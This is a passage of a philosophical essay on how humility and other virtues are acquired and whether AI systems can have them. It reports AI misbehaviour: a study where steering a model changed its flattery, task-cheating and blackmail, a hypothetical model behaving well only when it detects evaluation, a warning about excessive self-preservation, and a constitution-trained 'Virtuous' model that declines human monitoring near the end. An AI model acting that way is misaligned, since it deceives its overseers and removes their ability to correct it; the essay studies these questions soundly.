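The case for group life is stronger, because anthropologists have watched people practise levelling, and because reputation and the need for teachers give people clear reasons not to be arrogant. These are still only likely causes, since nobody observed how humility arose among early humans.

But how a trait originated does not settle whether another kind of being could have it, as the case of Marta and the bread showed. Even if human ancestors became humble because their companions mocked and expelled the arrogant, or because they knew they would die, a being that faces neither might still be humble. The storekeeper would be humble if it recognised its mistakes and regarded the farmers as its equals, even though nobody has ever belittled its work.

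## How do people come to have a virtue and not just perform its acts?

However humility arose in the species, each person has to acquire it. A young hunter can learn in an afternoon to call his kill tiny, but becoming humble takes longer, and he may never manage it. In the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle tried to explain how people get from the acts to the virtue.

### Learning by doing

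Aristotle thought that people do not have moral virtues by nature, but that their nature allows them to acquire them by habit. A stone cannot form a habit of rising, even if thrown upwards ten thousand times. Sight doesn't come from practice either, since people have it before they use it. Virtues are more like crafts. People become builders by building, and they become just by doing just acts. Practice can also make them worse, because someone who builds badly for years becomes a bad builder. Learners therefore need teachers, and Aristotle thought the habits people form in youth make "all the difference".

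Suppose four-year-old Leila has a bag of cherries and a little brother. At first she gives him half because her father tells her to. Later she knows without being reminded that she should share, though she couldn't say why. Aristotle thought a well-brought-up learner could start from the fact that something is right, without yet needing the reason. If things go well, she starts to enjoy sharing and to feel bad when she keeps too much. Praise and punishment can help with this, and Aristotle compared punishment to medicine. Eventually she understands why her brother should have half, and she gives it to him for that reason. Aristotle mentions each of these stages, though he doesn't set them out as a timetable.

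If Leila has to do just acts to become just, she seems to be just already. Aristotle answered that she can do what a just person would do without doing it as a just person does. For that, she must also act with knowledge, choose the act for its own sake and have a firm character. He thought that knowledge counted for little here and the other two conditions for everything, and that both come from practice. He compared people who only discuss virtue to patients who listen carefully to their doctor and then ignore the advice.

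Repetition could easily make Leila's habit of sharing firm, but it is harder to see how it could make her choose sharing for its own sake. If her father gave her a sweet every time she shared, she might acquire a firm habit of sharing for sweets. For Leila to become virtuous, practice therefore has to change what she enjoys, which is why Aristotle treats the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act as the sign of a person's character.

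Aristotle thought that people acquire intellectual virtues, including contemplative wisdom, mainly through teaching rather than habit, and so need experience and time. Habit probably still plays a part, since a student who has never practised concentrating on a hard problem will learn little even from a good teacher.

### Three bottles of wine

After a wedding, an aunt tells three cousins to help themselves to the leftover wine, and each takes one bottle. Only Ruth is non-acquisitive. She wants one for Sunday dinner and thinks no more about it. Sam wants a whole case and has to talk himself out of it, so he is self-controlled. Peter wants a case too, but he pretends not to because his aunt is watching.

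In the second book of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that a man who abstains from pleasures but resents it is self-indulgent, and by that standard Sam is self-indulgent. Later he puts people who master their bad appetites in a separate class, better than people who give in but not yet virtuous. Kant, who understood virtue as strength against inclination, would have thought better of Sam. Sam may also be partway through the process Leila went through, and if he takes one bottle often enough, he may stop wanting the case.

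Peter's restraint is to non-acquisitiveness what false modesty is to modesty. Benjamin Franklin described a subtler case in his *Autobiography*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that he added humility to his list of virtues to acquire only after a Quaker friend told him that he was often overbearing and insolent in conversation. He then made it a rule not to contradict people outright, and he replaced words such as "certainly" with "I imagine". This went against his inclinations at first but became easy, and he believed that nobody had heard him say anything dogmatic for fifty years. Even so, he admitted that he had been much more successful in acquiring the appearance of humility than the reality, and added that if he ever overcame his pride, he would probably be proud of his humility.

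Franklin practised for decades and his new manner became second nature, so by Aristotle's account it seems he should have become humble. He may have failed because he practised a way of talking and so acquired only that. He also liked that people accepted his proposals more readily, so he wasn't choosing modest speech only for its own sake. He might have got further if he had practised asking himself, before each argument, what the other person knew that he didn't. But Franklin may have been too hard on himself. He told his readers that he was still proud, and on one account, owning one's limitations is a large part of humility.

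### What children know and what they do

Musholt (2026) reviews research on how children develop intellectual humility, which concerns the limits of one's knowledge, and describes young children as humble and arrogant at once. Three-year-olds ask questions when something surprises them and recheck their evidence when another child disagrees with them. Yet young children are overconfident about what they know, and four- to six-year-olds often fail to notice the limits of their knowledge when they have only part of the information.

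Young children can show more humility in how they act than in what they say about themselves. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) varied how much three- and four-year-olds knew about the contents of a box. The children tended to take account of their ignorance when deciding whether to tell someone else what was inside, but they tended to overstate their knowledge when an adult asked them directly whether they knew. The way adults ask may partly explain this, since *Three-year-old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* reports that three-year-olds can say they don't know if the question is suited to them.

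Musholt separates these early behaviours from a reflective commitment to humility. Children get much better at judging their own and other people's knowledge between the ages of four and eight. But adolescence may be the critical period for the virtue, because by then people can understand why humility is valuable and choose it for that reason. This fits Aristotle's condition that the agent must choose the act for its own sake. Similarly, Mason notes that very young children take great pride in their scribbles and ignore great works of art, but she thinks it would be wrong to call them either humble or lacking in humility, because they are not yet fully developed moral agents.

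Children also get better at seeming modest as they grow up. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* (Ma, Chen and Yik, 2026) cites earlier findings that Chinese children aged 7 to 11 sometimes deny their own good deeds to appear modest, and that older children do so more. In the paper's own experiment, 97 Chinese children aged 5 to 11 and 49 adults heard about two pupils who each got two of four answers right, while their classmates got none. One pupil reported the score truthfully, and the other claimed to have got everything wrong.

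| Judgement | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil who lied was more modest | 56% | 90% |
| The truthful pupil deserved more praise | 69% | 51% |
| Other people would like the truthful pupil more | 64% | 37% |

The adults' answers about praise and liking did not differ significantly from an even split. Most adults had evidently learned that a lie can count as modest, but only about half the children had. The pupil may have lied to spare his classmates' feelings, so the lie doesn't show that he was falsely modest. But the results suggest that children learn which statements count as modest at about the same age they become able to value modesty, so an older child's polite denial could reflect either kind of learning.

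Sharing follows a similar course. According to *Children consider others' need and reputation in costly sharing decisions*, children reliably help others at 18 months, usually start in the preschool years to share things they can spare, and make costly gifts later. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave children aged 3 to 8 stickers of their own and let them share some with another child. Children of all ages said they should share equally, but only the 7- and 8-year-olds did.

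The younger children might have intended to share and then found the stickers too tempting. *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers* gives this explanation some support, because preschoolers shared more after a prompt related to self-control. But Smith and colleagues found that the younger children correctly predicted they would favour themselves. So they were unlike Sam on a bad day, who means to take one bottle and comes home with twelve. They knew the rule but gave it little weight. Self-control could still help such children share more, even if a lack of it isn't the main reason they share so little.

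*Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* compared children's quick decisions with those they made after deliberating. Only the considered decisions became more generous with age, and by age 9 or 10 they were as generous as the quick ones. We would expect this if children were coming to choose generosity for good reasons. But children also become more sensitive to their reputation at around 8, so a nine-year-old who thinks before she shares may be thinking about how she will look.

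These experiments measure what children give away, but non-acquisitiveness also concerns what they want. A boy who gives away five stickers and resents it scores the same as one who gives away five and forgets about them.

### What parents and teachers contribute

In *Does intellectual humility transmit intergenerationally?*, researchers studied 108 parents, most of them college graduates, and their children aged 7 to 10. The parents rated their own humility in a questionnaire. The researchers also counted how often the parents, when explaining things, mentioned the limits of their knowledge or ways to handle uncertainty. The children rated how well they could answer questions about animals and vehicles.

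The two measures of the parents' humility were unrelated. The more parents acknowledged gaps in their knowledge, the humbler their children were about what they knew, as the researchers expected. But parents who rated themselves as humbler had less humble children. Musholt suggests that self-ratings can mislead because humble people are likely to underrate their humility and arrogant people to overrate it. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that children learn from what their parents do rather than from what they think of themselves. It doesn't show that the parents' example caused the similarity, because families also share genes and much else.

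Experiments on teachers come closer to testing the effect of example. Porter, Leary and Cimpian (2026), in *Teachers' intellectual humility benefits adolescents' interest and learning*, gave 767 undergraduates descriptions of a class in which the teacher expressed intellectual humility, recommended it to students, or didn't mention it. Students expected to feel most comfortable admitting ignorance or mistakes in the class whose teacher expressed humility, and to feel more accepted there. Porter and colleagues also studied 411 high school students, who were more interested in classes when they thought their teachers were humble. These results are good evidence that a teacher's example makes it easier to perform humble acts, but weaker evidence about character, since a student who admits confusion to one kind teacher may still bluff everywhere else.

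A teacher who tries to set an example of humility by telling her pupils how humble she is no longer seems humble. *'Here's me being humble'* (2024) calls this the "Modeling Paradox". The teachers in Porter's experiments avoid it by admitting confusion and mistakes instead of drawing attention to their humility. For example, a maths teacher can say that she has lost a minus sign and needs to start again, without asking the class to admire her for it.

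Examples only help learners who can admire them. Mason describes a runner, Anna, who sees that someone else is faster and wants to learn from her, whereas Uriah Heep sees others doing well and schemes to bring them down. Mason concludes that humility helps people improve, because humble people can notice their own failings, listen to advice and choose good models. If so, a child may need a little humility before she can learn more of it.

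Deliberate training has achieved much less. Musholt reports that several techniques have raised adults' humility for between a few minutes and over a month, but that researchers have hardly tested any on children or adolescents. In two experiments reported in *Can reasoning make you humble?*, Ruzzante, Nuti Budini Gattai and colleagues gave people knowledge tests that could show them how much they didn't know. Participants' intellectual humility increased in both experiments, but only slightly.

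Classroom habits may matter more than single exercises. In *Developing intellectual humility in middle and high school students*, Porter and Valant (2026) write that classrooms focused on learning, rather than on looking brilliant, made sixth and seventh graders humbler. Musholt describes what appears to be the same research more cautiously, saying that such teaching predicted increases in the humility students expressed. This doesn't establish that the teaching caused the increases, because humbler students may also bring out this kind of teaching. Musholt adds that a programme that lowers confidence could help the average pupil but harm those who already doubt themselves too much.

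### Does this learning require vulnerability?

All these children began life helpless, and some theorists think they could not have learned to be good otherwise. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that people learn to reason for themselves only because others have cared for them. A small child acts on whatever it wants at the moment. To learn to ask whether its wants are good, it has to trust adults who look after it without expecting repayment and sometimes tell it that it is wrong. Illness, injury and old age later make people dependent again. MacIntyre thought people therefore need what he called "virtues of acknowledged dependence" (quoted in Mason), which help them give and receive care without keeping accounts. He criticised Aristotle's ideal of the great-souled man, who is ashamed to receive benefits and prefers to forget them.

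MacIntyre makes a strong case that human learners depend on other people, but it is less clear that they must depend on them for food and safety as well as for correction. A child who never fell ill or went hungry would still need someone to point out that she had kept most of the cherries. His remarks about illness and old age mainly explain why adults find these virtues useful rather than how children acquire them.

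The psychologist Martin Hoffman gave feeling a larger role. Newborn babies often cry when they hear another baby cry, and he treated this as an early form of empathic distress, or discomfort at someone else's suffering. As children learn that other people have their own minds, this discomfort turns into concern for the sufferer. Parents can build on it. When a boy pushes his sister over, his father can point out that the push made her cry. The boy then feels sorry for her and guilty about what he did, so the rule against pushing matters to him in a way that an order might not.

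Darcia Narvaez, another psychologist, puts more weight on how adults treat infants. She argues that babies need plenty of touch, quick responses when they are upset and several affectionate caregivers, and that those who lack such care tend to become preoccupied with protecting themselves. On this account, vulnerability helps a child become good only if someone responds to it well, since neglected babies are at least as vulnerable as others. The effect of early care is difficult to measure because affectionate parents also differ from neglectful ones in the genes they pass on and the homes they provide.

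Children can also learn norms without anyone getting hurt. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* describes experiments in which three-year-olds watched an adult use an object once, inferred that this was the correct use, and protested when someone used it differently. By age five, children make up their own rules for new games. Between the ages of about 7 and 10, children's generosity begins to differ more from one society to another, which suggests that they are picking up local customs. German children aged 6 to 9 shared more when researchers told them they could share as they thought they should than when researchers told them they could share as they wished.

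Copying and instruction do not explain everything, however, since the three-year-olds with the stickers already knew the rule and ignored it. Empathy is a plausible reason the rule comes to carry more weight, and so is children's concern for their own reputation, which increases at around 8. The study of costly sharing found that children also consider the other child's need and reputation. What children are thinking about also affects how much they give. In *Young dictators*, British and Indian children aged 7 and 8 gave less after talking about themselves.

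The relevant need in these experiments is the recipient's. In principle, a giver could notice that another child has no stickers without ever having gone short herself. It is harder to say whether she would care if she had never felt any distress, because every child in these experiments has felt it. The research therefore supports the claim that human beings usually learn virtue through dependence and shared feeling, but it cannot show that this is the only way.

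### Signs of a disposition

If the aunt leaves the room, Peter will probably go back for the rest of his case. Psychologists create a similar situation with the Dictator Game, in which a person divides goods with a stranger. *Young dictators* explains that the game is appealing because it happens only once, so the stranger cannot return the favour, and because researchers can make it anonymous. Anonymity exposes a pretender who believes that nobody can identify him. But it doesn't separate Sam from Ruth, since Sam restrains himself for his own reasons and not because his aunt is watching.

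A greater temptation might reveal the difference between the cousins. If the aunt offers them a cellar of rare wine, Sam's resolve may fail, while Ruth still has no use for more than a few bottles. Having more to lose also tests humility. Admitting a mistake that ruins ten years of research is much harder than admitting one about the date of a battle. One failure under extreme pressure does not show that someone lacks a virtue, though, because even a firm character can break.

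New situations show whether a learner has picked up more than a routine. Musholt points out that a person may be humble about gun control but not at all about vaccine mandates. Porter and Valant designed a test for schools and tried it on 961 students at three high schools. Each student gave an opinion on a controversial issue, such as banning phones, and could then ask to read comments and research findings for or against it. The researchers recorded how much opposing material the students opened, how they reacted to it and whether they revised their views. This is better than asking students whether they are humble, but opening a comment takes only a click, and a student who does so on one issue may not do so on another. The scores agreed closely with those from an established humility questionnaire, but this is only modest reassurance because parents' answers to such a questionnaire didn't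 match their behaviour.

Since a virtue also requires acting for good reasons, Musholt proposes that researchers ask people why they act humbly. People may do so to find the truth or avoid error, or to look good or avoid looking foolish. Researchers would have to ask repeatedly and in different settings, because a single answer could reflect a passing mood, and people are not always honest about their motives, even with themselves.

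Franklin would be difficult to test in these ways. He often published under invented names, so one could check whether he was as undogmatic when nobody knew who was writing. But he knew that a cautious tone persuades readers, which gave him a reason to use one even under an invented name. It would be more revealing to know what he did when he discovered in private that an opinion he had never told anyone was wrong.

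## Could a system without a body or stakes have a virtue?

Franklin had pride to overcome and fifty years to practise humility, whereas a language model can replace "certainly" with "I imagine" as soon as someone tells it to. Many philosophers conclude that such a system can acquire only the appearance of a virtue, which is all Franklin thought he had acquired. Others reply that a system has the virtue if the right reasons reliably guide what it does, whatever it is made of.

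### The case against

People who deny that AI systems can have virtues usually argue that a virtuous agent has the right feelings, chooses its acts for the right reasons, and has practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and what to do about it. They say AI systems have none of these. According to *Virtuous AI?* (Tabaczek, 2024), the philosophers Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp reached this conclusion in 2022, though they accepted that AI systems can behave virtuously.

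Tabaczek's answer depends on how much the definition of virtue requires. On a minimal definition, a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition that improves the use of some power, so a program that learned to correct words missing from its dictionary might have one. Aquinas required more, because he thought that moral virtues produce pleasure or sorrow as well as good acts, and that temperance and courage chiefly concern the passions. A system without passions would have nothing for these two virtues to put in order. This argument is weaker for other virtues such as justice, which Aquinas placed in the will.

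In *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, Dorobantu (2024) suggests that an AI with almost unlimited time might wait for ever without any urge to hurry, and thinks something is lost when patience meets no inner resistance. Kant would agree. Aristotle would not require this resistance, but he would still expect a virtuous person to take pleasure in acting well.

The premise about choice is harder to defend. Schuurman (2023), in *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that responsible agents must control what they do and be aware of it. He thinks a neural network does neither, because its trained weights determine its output for any given input and it has no more awareness than a spreadsheet. But an honest trader's character also determines what she will do when a customer overpays, and people trust her for that reason. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, also doubt that AI systems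 can have virtues of their own, but they think this doubt should not rest on a lack of control or knowledge. They cite evidence, some of it disputed, that people often don't know why they act and that hunger, tiredness and unnoticed cues influence their choices.

Whether a model is aware of anything depends on what "aware" means. Nobody knows whether language models have experiences, but they respond to the content of a request far more flexibly than a spreadsheet does. It is hard to tell what they are responding to. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* points out that an agent's behaviour may reveal nothing about why it behaved that way. If a model refuses to help a man forge his grandmother's will, it might have refused because forgery would rob the other heirs, or because the word "forge" usually came before refusals in its training. One could test this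 by asking instead for help "tidying up" her signature and seeing whether the model still refuses.

Groff and Symons (2023) ask whether a machine could, even in principle, make the kind of wise judgements Aristotle expected from a responsible adult. Their example is a military robot that has to make decisions without human guidance. Tabaczek reports that they think it could not. One common reason for this view is that no list of rules covers every situation, so people have to learn wisdom from experience. This is a good objection to older AI systems, which followed rules written by programmers, but a weaker one to language models, which learn from vast numbers of examples. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* adds that judging a virtue requires considering how a disposition fares in the agent's life as a whole, and it is unclear what would count as the whole life of a language model.

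Vallor and Vierkant think that AI systems lack vulnerability to other people. They compare responsible agency to mountain biking because both are skills that need upkeep, and they think other people's resentment and gratitude help maintain responsible agency. Suppose a doctor misses a diagnosis and her patient is left disabled. She may never find out why she misread the symptoms, but the patient's sense of betrayal may make her humbler about her guesses, so that she checks more of them with a colleague. If an AI system makes the same mistake, the patient's anger doesn't affect it, and the many engineers and evaluators behind it may each have too small a part to feel answerable to the patient.

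This is a plausible account of how doctors stay humble, but it does not rule out other ways of producing the same effect. Developers can train a system on its mistaken diagnoses, and it may then recommend second opinions more often. Vallor and Vierkant reply that such training only improves a machine's tendencies, and that the machine's good conduct derives from people who understand the moral reasons for it. They cite a comparison with an asteroid, which does not become responsible just because somebody can steer it away from the Earth. But this reply depends on the machine's lack of understanding rather than its lack of vulnerability. A doctor who suffered over every mistake but never saw that overconfidence was the cause would not become humble either.

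None of these premises has much to do with death. Yacobi (2025) does claim in *The Ontological Barrier of Artificial Intelligence* that AI cannot grasp mortality, but gives little argument for it.

### Virtue by proxy

Sceptics who deny that machines have virtues still have to explain why some machines behave better than others. Schuurman's answer is "virtue-by-proxy", in which a program mimics a virtue on behalf of the people who made it. For example, a humble programmer expects to make mistakes, so she writes a program that checks for errors. Schuurman thinks a model tuned on people's ratings of its answers carries the virtues of the raters instead. He sees narrow limits to the idea, since a program can mimic empathy but cannot feel it, and he finds it hard to imagine how software could even approximate courage.

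In *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?*, Xu defends a similar idea of "delegated virtues", based on Aquinas. Xu discusses a proposed moral adviser that would question people about their decisions, for instance by asking whether they had noticed a contradiction between two of their claims. Such an adviser could help people become more virtuous, although it has no soul and is not directed toward God, whom Aquinas considered the ultimate end of virtue.

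These proposals rightly keep responsibility with people, but a product may not share its maker's character. An arrogant programmer may check thoroughly for errors because crashes embarrass him. A humble team may produce a model that states guesses as facts, and raters in a hurry may reward a modest tone without checking whether the answer is correct. Finding out whether a model will admit its mistakes therefore requires examining the model itself.

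The idea of a proxy also does not explain when a trait becomes the learner's own. Marta's daughter learned to take one loaf by copying her mother, but we would not say she has the virtue only by proxy, because she now has her own reasons for taking one.

### Zare's three levels

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Marzieh Zare (2026) asks what a machine would need to have a character of its own. Zare starts with emotions because Aristotle thought that virtue concerns feeling as well as action.

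At level 1, a system has internal representations of emotion concepts that affect what it does. Zare places current language models at this level. In one study that Zare cites, researchers altered such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed how often it flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail. These results don't show that the model feels anything, since it could have learned how fear and anger are related from human writing without feeling either.

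At level 2, a system also has internal variables that track what it needs to keep working, and changes in them directly reorganise its behaviour. Zare puts some simple self-regulating robots at this level. At level 3, a system also has continuity over time and an integrated self-model. Zare thinks only a level 3 system can have a character, whether good or bad. The levels do not measure consciousness, and reaching level 3 would not prove that a system has experiences.

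### Three conditions for character

Zare's first condition is that some variables must matter to the system's own continuation. Non-biological ones, such as a battery level, a damaged sensor or an irreversible failure, could qualify as long as they affect how the system controls itself and are not just part of a description.

Suppose a prompt tells a language model that its battery is at 2 per cent. The model may write anxiously about shutting down, but it can also ignore the sentence, and a later sentence can contradict it. A robot whose real battery is at 2 per cent will soon stop, whatever anyone writes. Similarly, the immortal storekeeper could cross out a ledger note that the lamp oil is low, but the lamp would still go out once the oil was gone.

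Zare accepts the objection that, if emotions are defined by what they do, it should not matter whether a warning arrives as text or as a voltage. The variable has to be "non-optional and consequential", so a written warning would be enough if the system could not disregard it and its operation really depended on it.

The second condition is continuity over time, which requires more than a record of past conversations. A woman can read about a quarrel in a stranger's diary without resenting anyone. To resent it, she has to remember it as something that happened to her, and it has to change what she expects and values. Many AI systems can now look up earlier conversations, but Zare doubts that this gives them that kind of continuity. Zare also accepts other researchers' suggestion that memory depends on a continuous awareness of one's own activity, which language models lack too.

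The third condition is a self-model that connects the stakes and the history to one agent. It tracks the agent's abilities, limits and commitments, and its values do not change with each new prompt. Zare cites evidence that current models do not meet this condition, because the values they express become less stable as conversations get longer, and researchers can strengthen or weaken their character traits. According to Zare, a system with continuity but no stakes is only a database, and a self-model without continuity or stakes may only manage a persona.

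Zare also describes practical wisdom with two equations. Let xₜ be the agent's internal state at step t of an interaction, cₜ the situation it is in, ĉₜ its own estimate of that situation, and aₜ its action:

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, cₜ)

aₜ = π(xₜ, ĉₜ)

F determines the agent's next state, and π is its policy for choosing actions. Suppose two doctors have the same policy of calling a specialist whenever a case is serious. If only one of them realises that a particular case is serious, only she will call. The doctors differ in ĉₜ, their estimate of the situation, and practical wisdom includes getting that estimate right.

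Zare defines a set of appropriate internal states for each situation. In Zare's account, an agent has a virtue to the extent that its states reliably move into that set, stay there when wording or incentives change, and lead it to act for the right reasons. Zare's equations cannot determine which states are appropriate, so someone has to make that moral judgement separately. A system could also meet all three conditions and have a stable, cruel character.

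### Zare's proposed tests

Zare proposes three tests but reports no results from them. One, the grounding test, compares a real constraint with a description of one. Researchers could compare how a software agent behaves when its tool calls really run out with how it behaves when it only reads that they are running out. If it reorganises its plans only under the real limit, the limit is affecting it as more than something it reads about. This still might not show that anything matters to the agent. An accountant may rewrite a department's plans when its money runs out without caring about the department.

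In the perturbation-and-release test, researchers push a model's internal activity away from its usual pattern, hold it there for a while, then stop and check whether the model returns to appropriate responses without any reminder of its original instructions. Almost any system drifts back when the pushing stops, so they also need a comparison model that behaves equally well in ordinary evaluations but for a different reason. For instance, developers might have trained it to recognise the signs of an evaluation. It would then resemble Peter at the wedding, who took one bottle because his aunt was watching. If both models recover in the same way, the test has failed to distinguish them.

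The longitudinal test would follow an embodied agent with a memory as it gains experience. Researchers could withhold the record of someone's past help and check whether the agent still treats that person differently. They would also check whether it applies what it has learned to new situations, and whether it can revise a commitment that conflicts with its higher values.

### Does a virtue need stakes and a history?

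Functionalists about virtue agree with Zare that what a system is made of does not matter, but they can ask why stakes, a history and a self-model should matter. On their view, a virtue is just a robust disposition to act well for the right reasons. Ohlhorst (2025), in *Virtues for AI*, describes Howard and Muntean's version, moral functionalism, on which an agent's goodness depends on how its decisions follow from its inputs and earlier states.

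This differs from the behaviourist view, which Vallor and Vierkant reject, that reliably following moral norms is enough. A functionalist can distinguish Ruth from Peter, although each took one bottle of wine, because their reasons differed. *Clockwork Courage* (Okamoto, 2023) comes closer to behaviourism by suggesting that it may be enough if human evaluators accept that an AI appears to have a virtue, a standard Peter would meet while his aunt was in the room.

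Ohlhorst distinguishes two standards that a functionalist might use. Reliabilists count a disposition as a virtue if it reliably produces good results, as an archer's skill does. Responsibilists also require good motives. Ohlhorst thought that the AI systems of early 2025 had some reliabilist virtues, more like the sharpness of a knife than the virtues of a knight, but that many of the systems could not weigh reasons. The latter judgement is out of date, because newer models often work through considerations at length before they answer. It is still unclear whether the considerations they write down determine their answers.

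Two human cases count against Zare's conditions. A man with severe amnesia may be kind to every nurse he meets even though he can't remember this morning and his recent past no longer adds to his history. A dying woman may have stopped caring about her own survival and still want her nurse to get home safely, so her kindness does not depend on that concern.

Zare could reply that both of them became kind when they had working memories and lives to protect. The conditions would then be about how people acquire virtues, and a language model acquires its dispositions differently. A model's weights also stay the same between conversations unless someone changes them, so it could have a stable disposition without remembering anyone.

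But the dying woman still cares what happens to the nurse. If nothing matters to a system, it is hard to see how the nurse's safety could be its reason for doing anything. The main disagreement is therefore whether something can matter to a system for which nothing can go well or badly. If it can, the system could have a virtue without stakes of its own; otherwise, even the functionalist, who requires acting for the right reasons, must accept that virtue requires stakes.

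Okamoto tries to avoid this problem by proposing "virtual virtues" for robots. On Aristotle's view, virtues help the people who have them to live well. Virtual virtues would instead serve the people whom a robot affects, so the robot would not need a happiness of its own. This also helps with an objection by Ryan Tonkens, who imagines a virtuous robot clown that may invent new tricks but may not resign. If the clown had interests of its own, building it for one job would resemble slavery. Okamoto gives good reasons to want robots with such traits, but doesn't show that the traits would be the robots' own virtues, since a handrail also serves other people's well-being without having virtues.

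### From courage to humility

Courage depends on stakes more than any other virtue, because it requires risking something of one's own, and a system with nothing to lose cannot do that. Such a system could at most stay steady when the people it protects are in danger.

Non-acquisitiveness is less demanding. Even a system without appetites can have something to restrain, as the example of calculating pi showed. Dorobantu suggests that an AI might come to value using as few resources as possible to reach its goals. This would be thrift rather than non-acquisitiveness, because a system could waste nothing and still take over every computer in the world to calculate pi. It would show non-acquisitiveness more clearly if it left a hospital's server alone because the patients needed it, even though using the server would speed up its work. Giving the system stakes might make such restraint harder,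 since Zare warns that a system with a stake in its own continuation could become excessively self-preserving.

Contemplation seems to need neither fear nor hunger. Tabaczek allows that rational thought may not require emotion, but doubts that AI could have what Aquinas called understanding, an intuitive grasp of first principles, or wisdom, which considers the highest causes. The difficulty for a functionalist is that contemplation is done for its own sake, whereas a language model usually attends to whatever its user asks about. Dorobantu imagines a conscious AI whose curiosity would not depend on any immediate use. If such a system kept returning to an old proof when no user or reward required it, that would be some evidence of contemplation. Zare would still ask whether the interest was the system's own and whether it lasted.

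Humility about errors may need stakes least of all, because a system makes errors whether or not they matter to it. It can detect them, report them and allow for them without fear. Other parts of humility are more demanding. Whitcomb and colleagues would expect the system to regret its limitations, and Mason would expect it to care about the work itself.

### Two models that admit they may be wrong

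Suppose two language models each answer 100 questions, get 80 right, and add "I may be wrong" to 20 answers. The random model chooses those 20 by chance, while the tracking model chooses exactly the 20 it gets wrong. The table shows the average result for the random model.

| Answers | Random model | Tracking model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with a warning | 16 | 0 |
| Wrong, with a warning | 4 | 20 |
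| Right, without a warning | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong, without a warning | 16 | 0 |

The random model's answers are 80 per cent right both with a warning (16 of 20) and without one (64 of 80), so its warnings carry no information about which answers are wrong. If a user looks up the correct answer wherever there is a warning, she will end up with 84 right answers from the random model and 100 from the tracking model. She could expect the same 84 by checking 20 of the random model's answers chosen at random. Someone who only counted the warnings would miss this difference and find the two models equally humble.

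The tracking model's warnings follow a real limit, and it needs no body or stakes to produce them. But the model makes poor use of them. Every answer with a warning is wrong, so "I may be wrong" is far too mild. The model should output "I don't know" instead, or look for a better answer. If the questions were all true-or-false, it could reverse those 20 answers and get everything right. Ohlhorst calls habits of this kind auxiliary virtues, because they help a reliable ability work better, and gives the example of a chatbot that checks Wikipedia before it answers.

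The model's success may also be limited to one kind of question. Ohlhorst points out that a system for diagnosing cancer from medical images may give an arbitrary answer when shown a completely different kind of picture, because it isn't sensitive to its own limits. The tracking model might likewise have learned which history questions it gets wrong and still be overconfident about medicine. It might also drop a justified warning when a user insists the answer is right, or defend a mistake after someone has pointed it out. Better training could correct these faults without giving the model anything to fear.

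It would be harder to give the model the right reasons. It may add warnings only because training penalised errors that lacked them, like the greedy manager who wanted a promotion. To have the virtue, it would have to add them because it cared about the truth or the person asking. On Zare's account, it would also have to treat the 20 errors as its own. One could test this by showing it those errors, attributing half of them to another model, and seeing whether it responded differently to the other half. A difference would be some evidence of a self-model, though the model might just be following the labels.

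The model may also be unable to regret its mistakes. If virtue requires the right feelings, this is a serious lack that better warnings would not make up for. But if humility consists in letting one's limits properly guide what one says and does, regret matters mainly because it keeps people attentive to their limits, and a system that stayed attentive without regret could still be humble.

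## What has training language models in virtue achieved?

Developers can train a model to report its mistakes without first settling whether it could regret them, and some now train models on written descriptions of a whole character. The trained models talk differently, but so did Benjamin Franklin after he gave up words such as "certainly", and by his own account he stayed proud. The question for each experiment is therefore whether the training changed a disposition or only a manner of speaking.

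*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) treats virtues in AI systems as fairly stable habits that hold up when incentives, partners or contexts change, which suggests a way to test for them. A model that admits a mistake to a friendly user may only be polite. If it also admits the mistake to an angry user, and in the middle of a long job when nobody has asked, it has something closer to a habit.

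### How a constitution shapes a model

The usual method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers first write a constitution, a statement of the principles or character they want. They then ask difficult questions of a model trained only to be helpful. If asked for a good way to steal a wallet, for example, it explains how to distract the victim. A model given the constitution then criticises this answer and rewrites it, often several times, until it fits those principles. The developers pair each question with its final answer and use many such pairs to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on selected examples.

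After fine-tuning, the model is more likely to give answers like those in the examples, even when it isn't shown the constitution. Leila likewise became more likely to share after sharing many times. But she gave away real cherries, while most of these examples contain only words, so a model might learn to sound principled without acting any differently.

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a long constitution of this kind. In the 2026 version, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". It asks Claude to be humble about the limits of its own view and to express no more confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to use power with restraint, refuse power it should not have, and cooperate with the people who oversee it. Restraint with power is close to non-acquisitiveness, since a model that declines access it has no good reason to hold is refusing to take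 more than it should.

### Virtuous and obedient models

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) used this method in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* to compare three characters, each defined by a constitution. Under the Virtuous constitution, based on the first four books of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a model should judge every instruction for itself, tell the truth, deal fairly with people and refuse to degrade itself. Under the Subordinate constitution, based on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave" in the *Politics*, a model should take its goals from humans and regard obedience as its own good. The Generic constitution, which draws on Anthropic's early work, combines ordinary principles of helpfulness and harmlessness.

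The Virtuous and Subordinate constitutions both produced refusals to help steal a wallet, so someone who asked only about wallets would have found the two models equally honest. The reasons were different: the Virtuous refusal was based on the model's own integrity, and the Subordinate one on its duty to serve humanity. The answers themselves differed when the model was asked whether it would be happy for humans to monitor its every move. In the rewritten Virtuous answer, the model declined, saying that monitoring would undermine its excellence in its role, while in the Subordinate answer it welcomed the monitoring.

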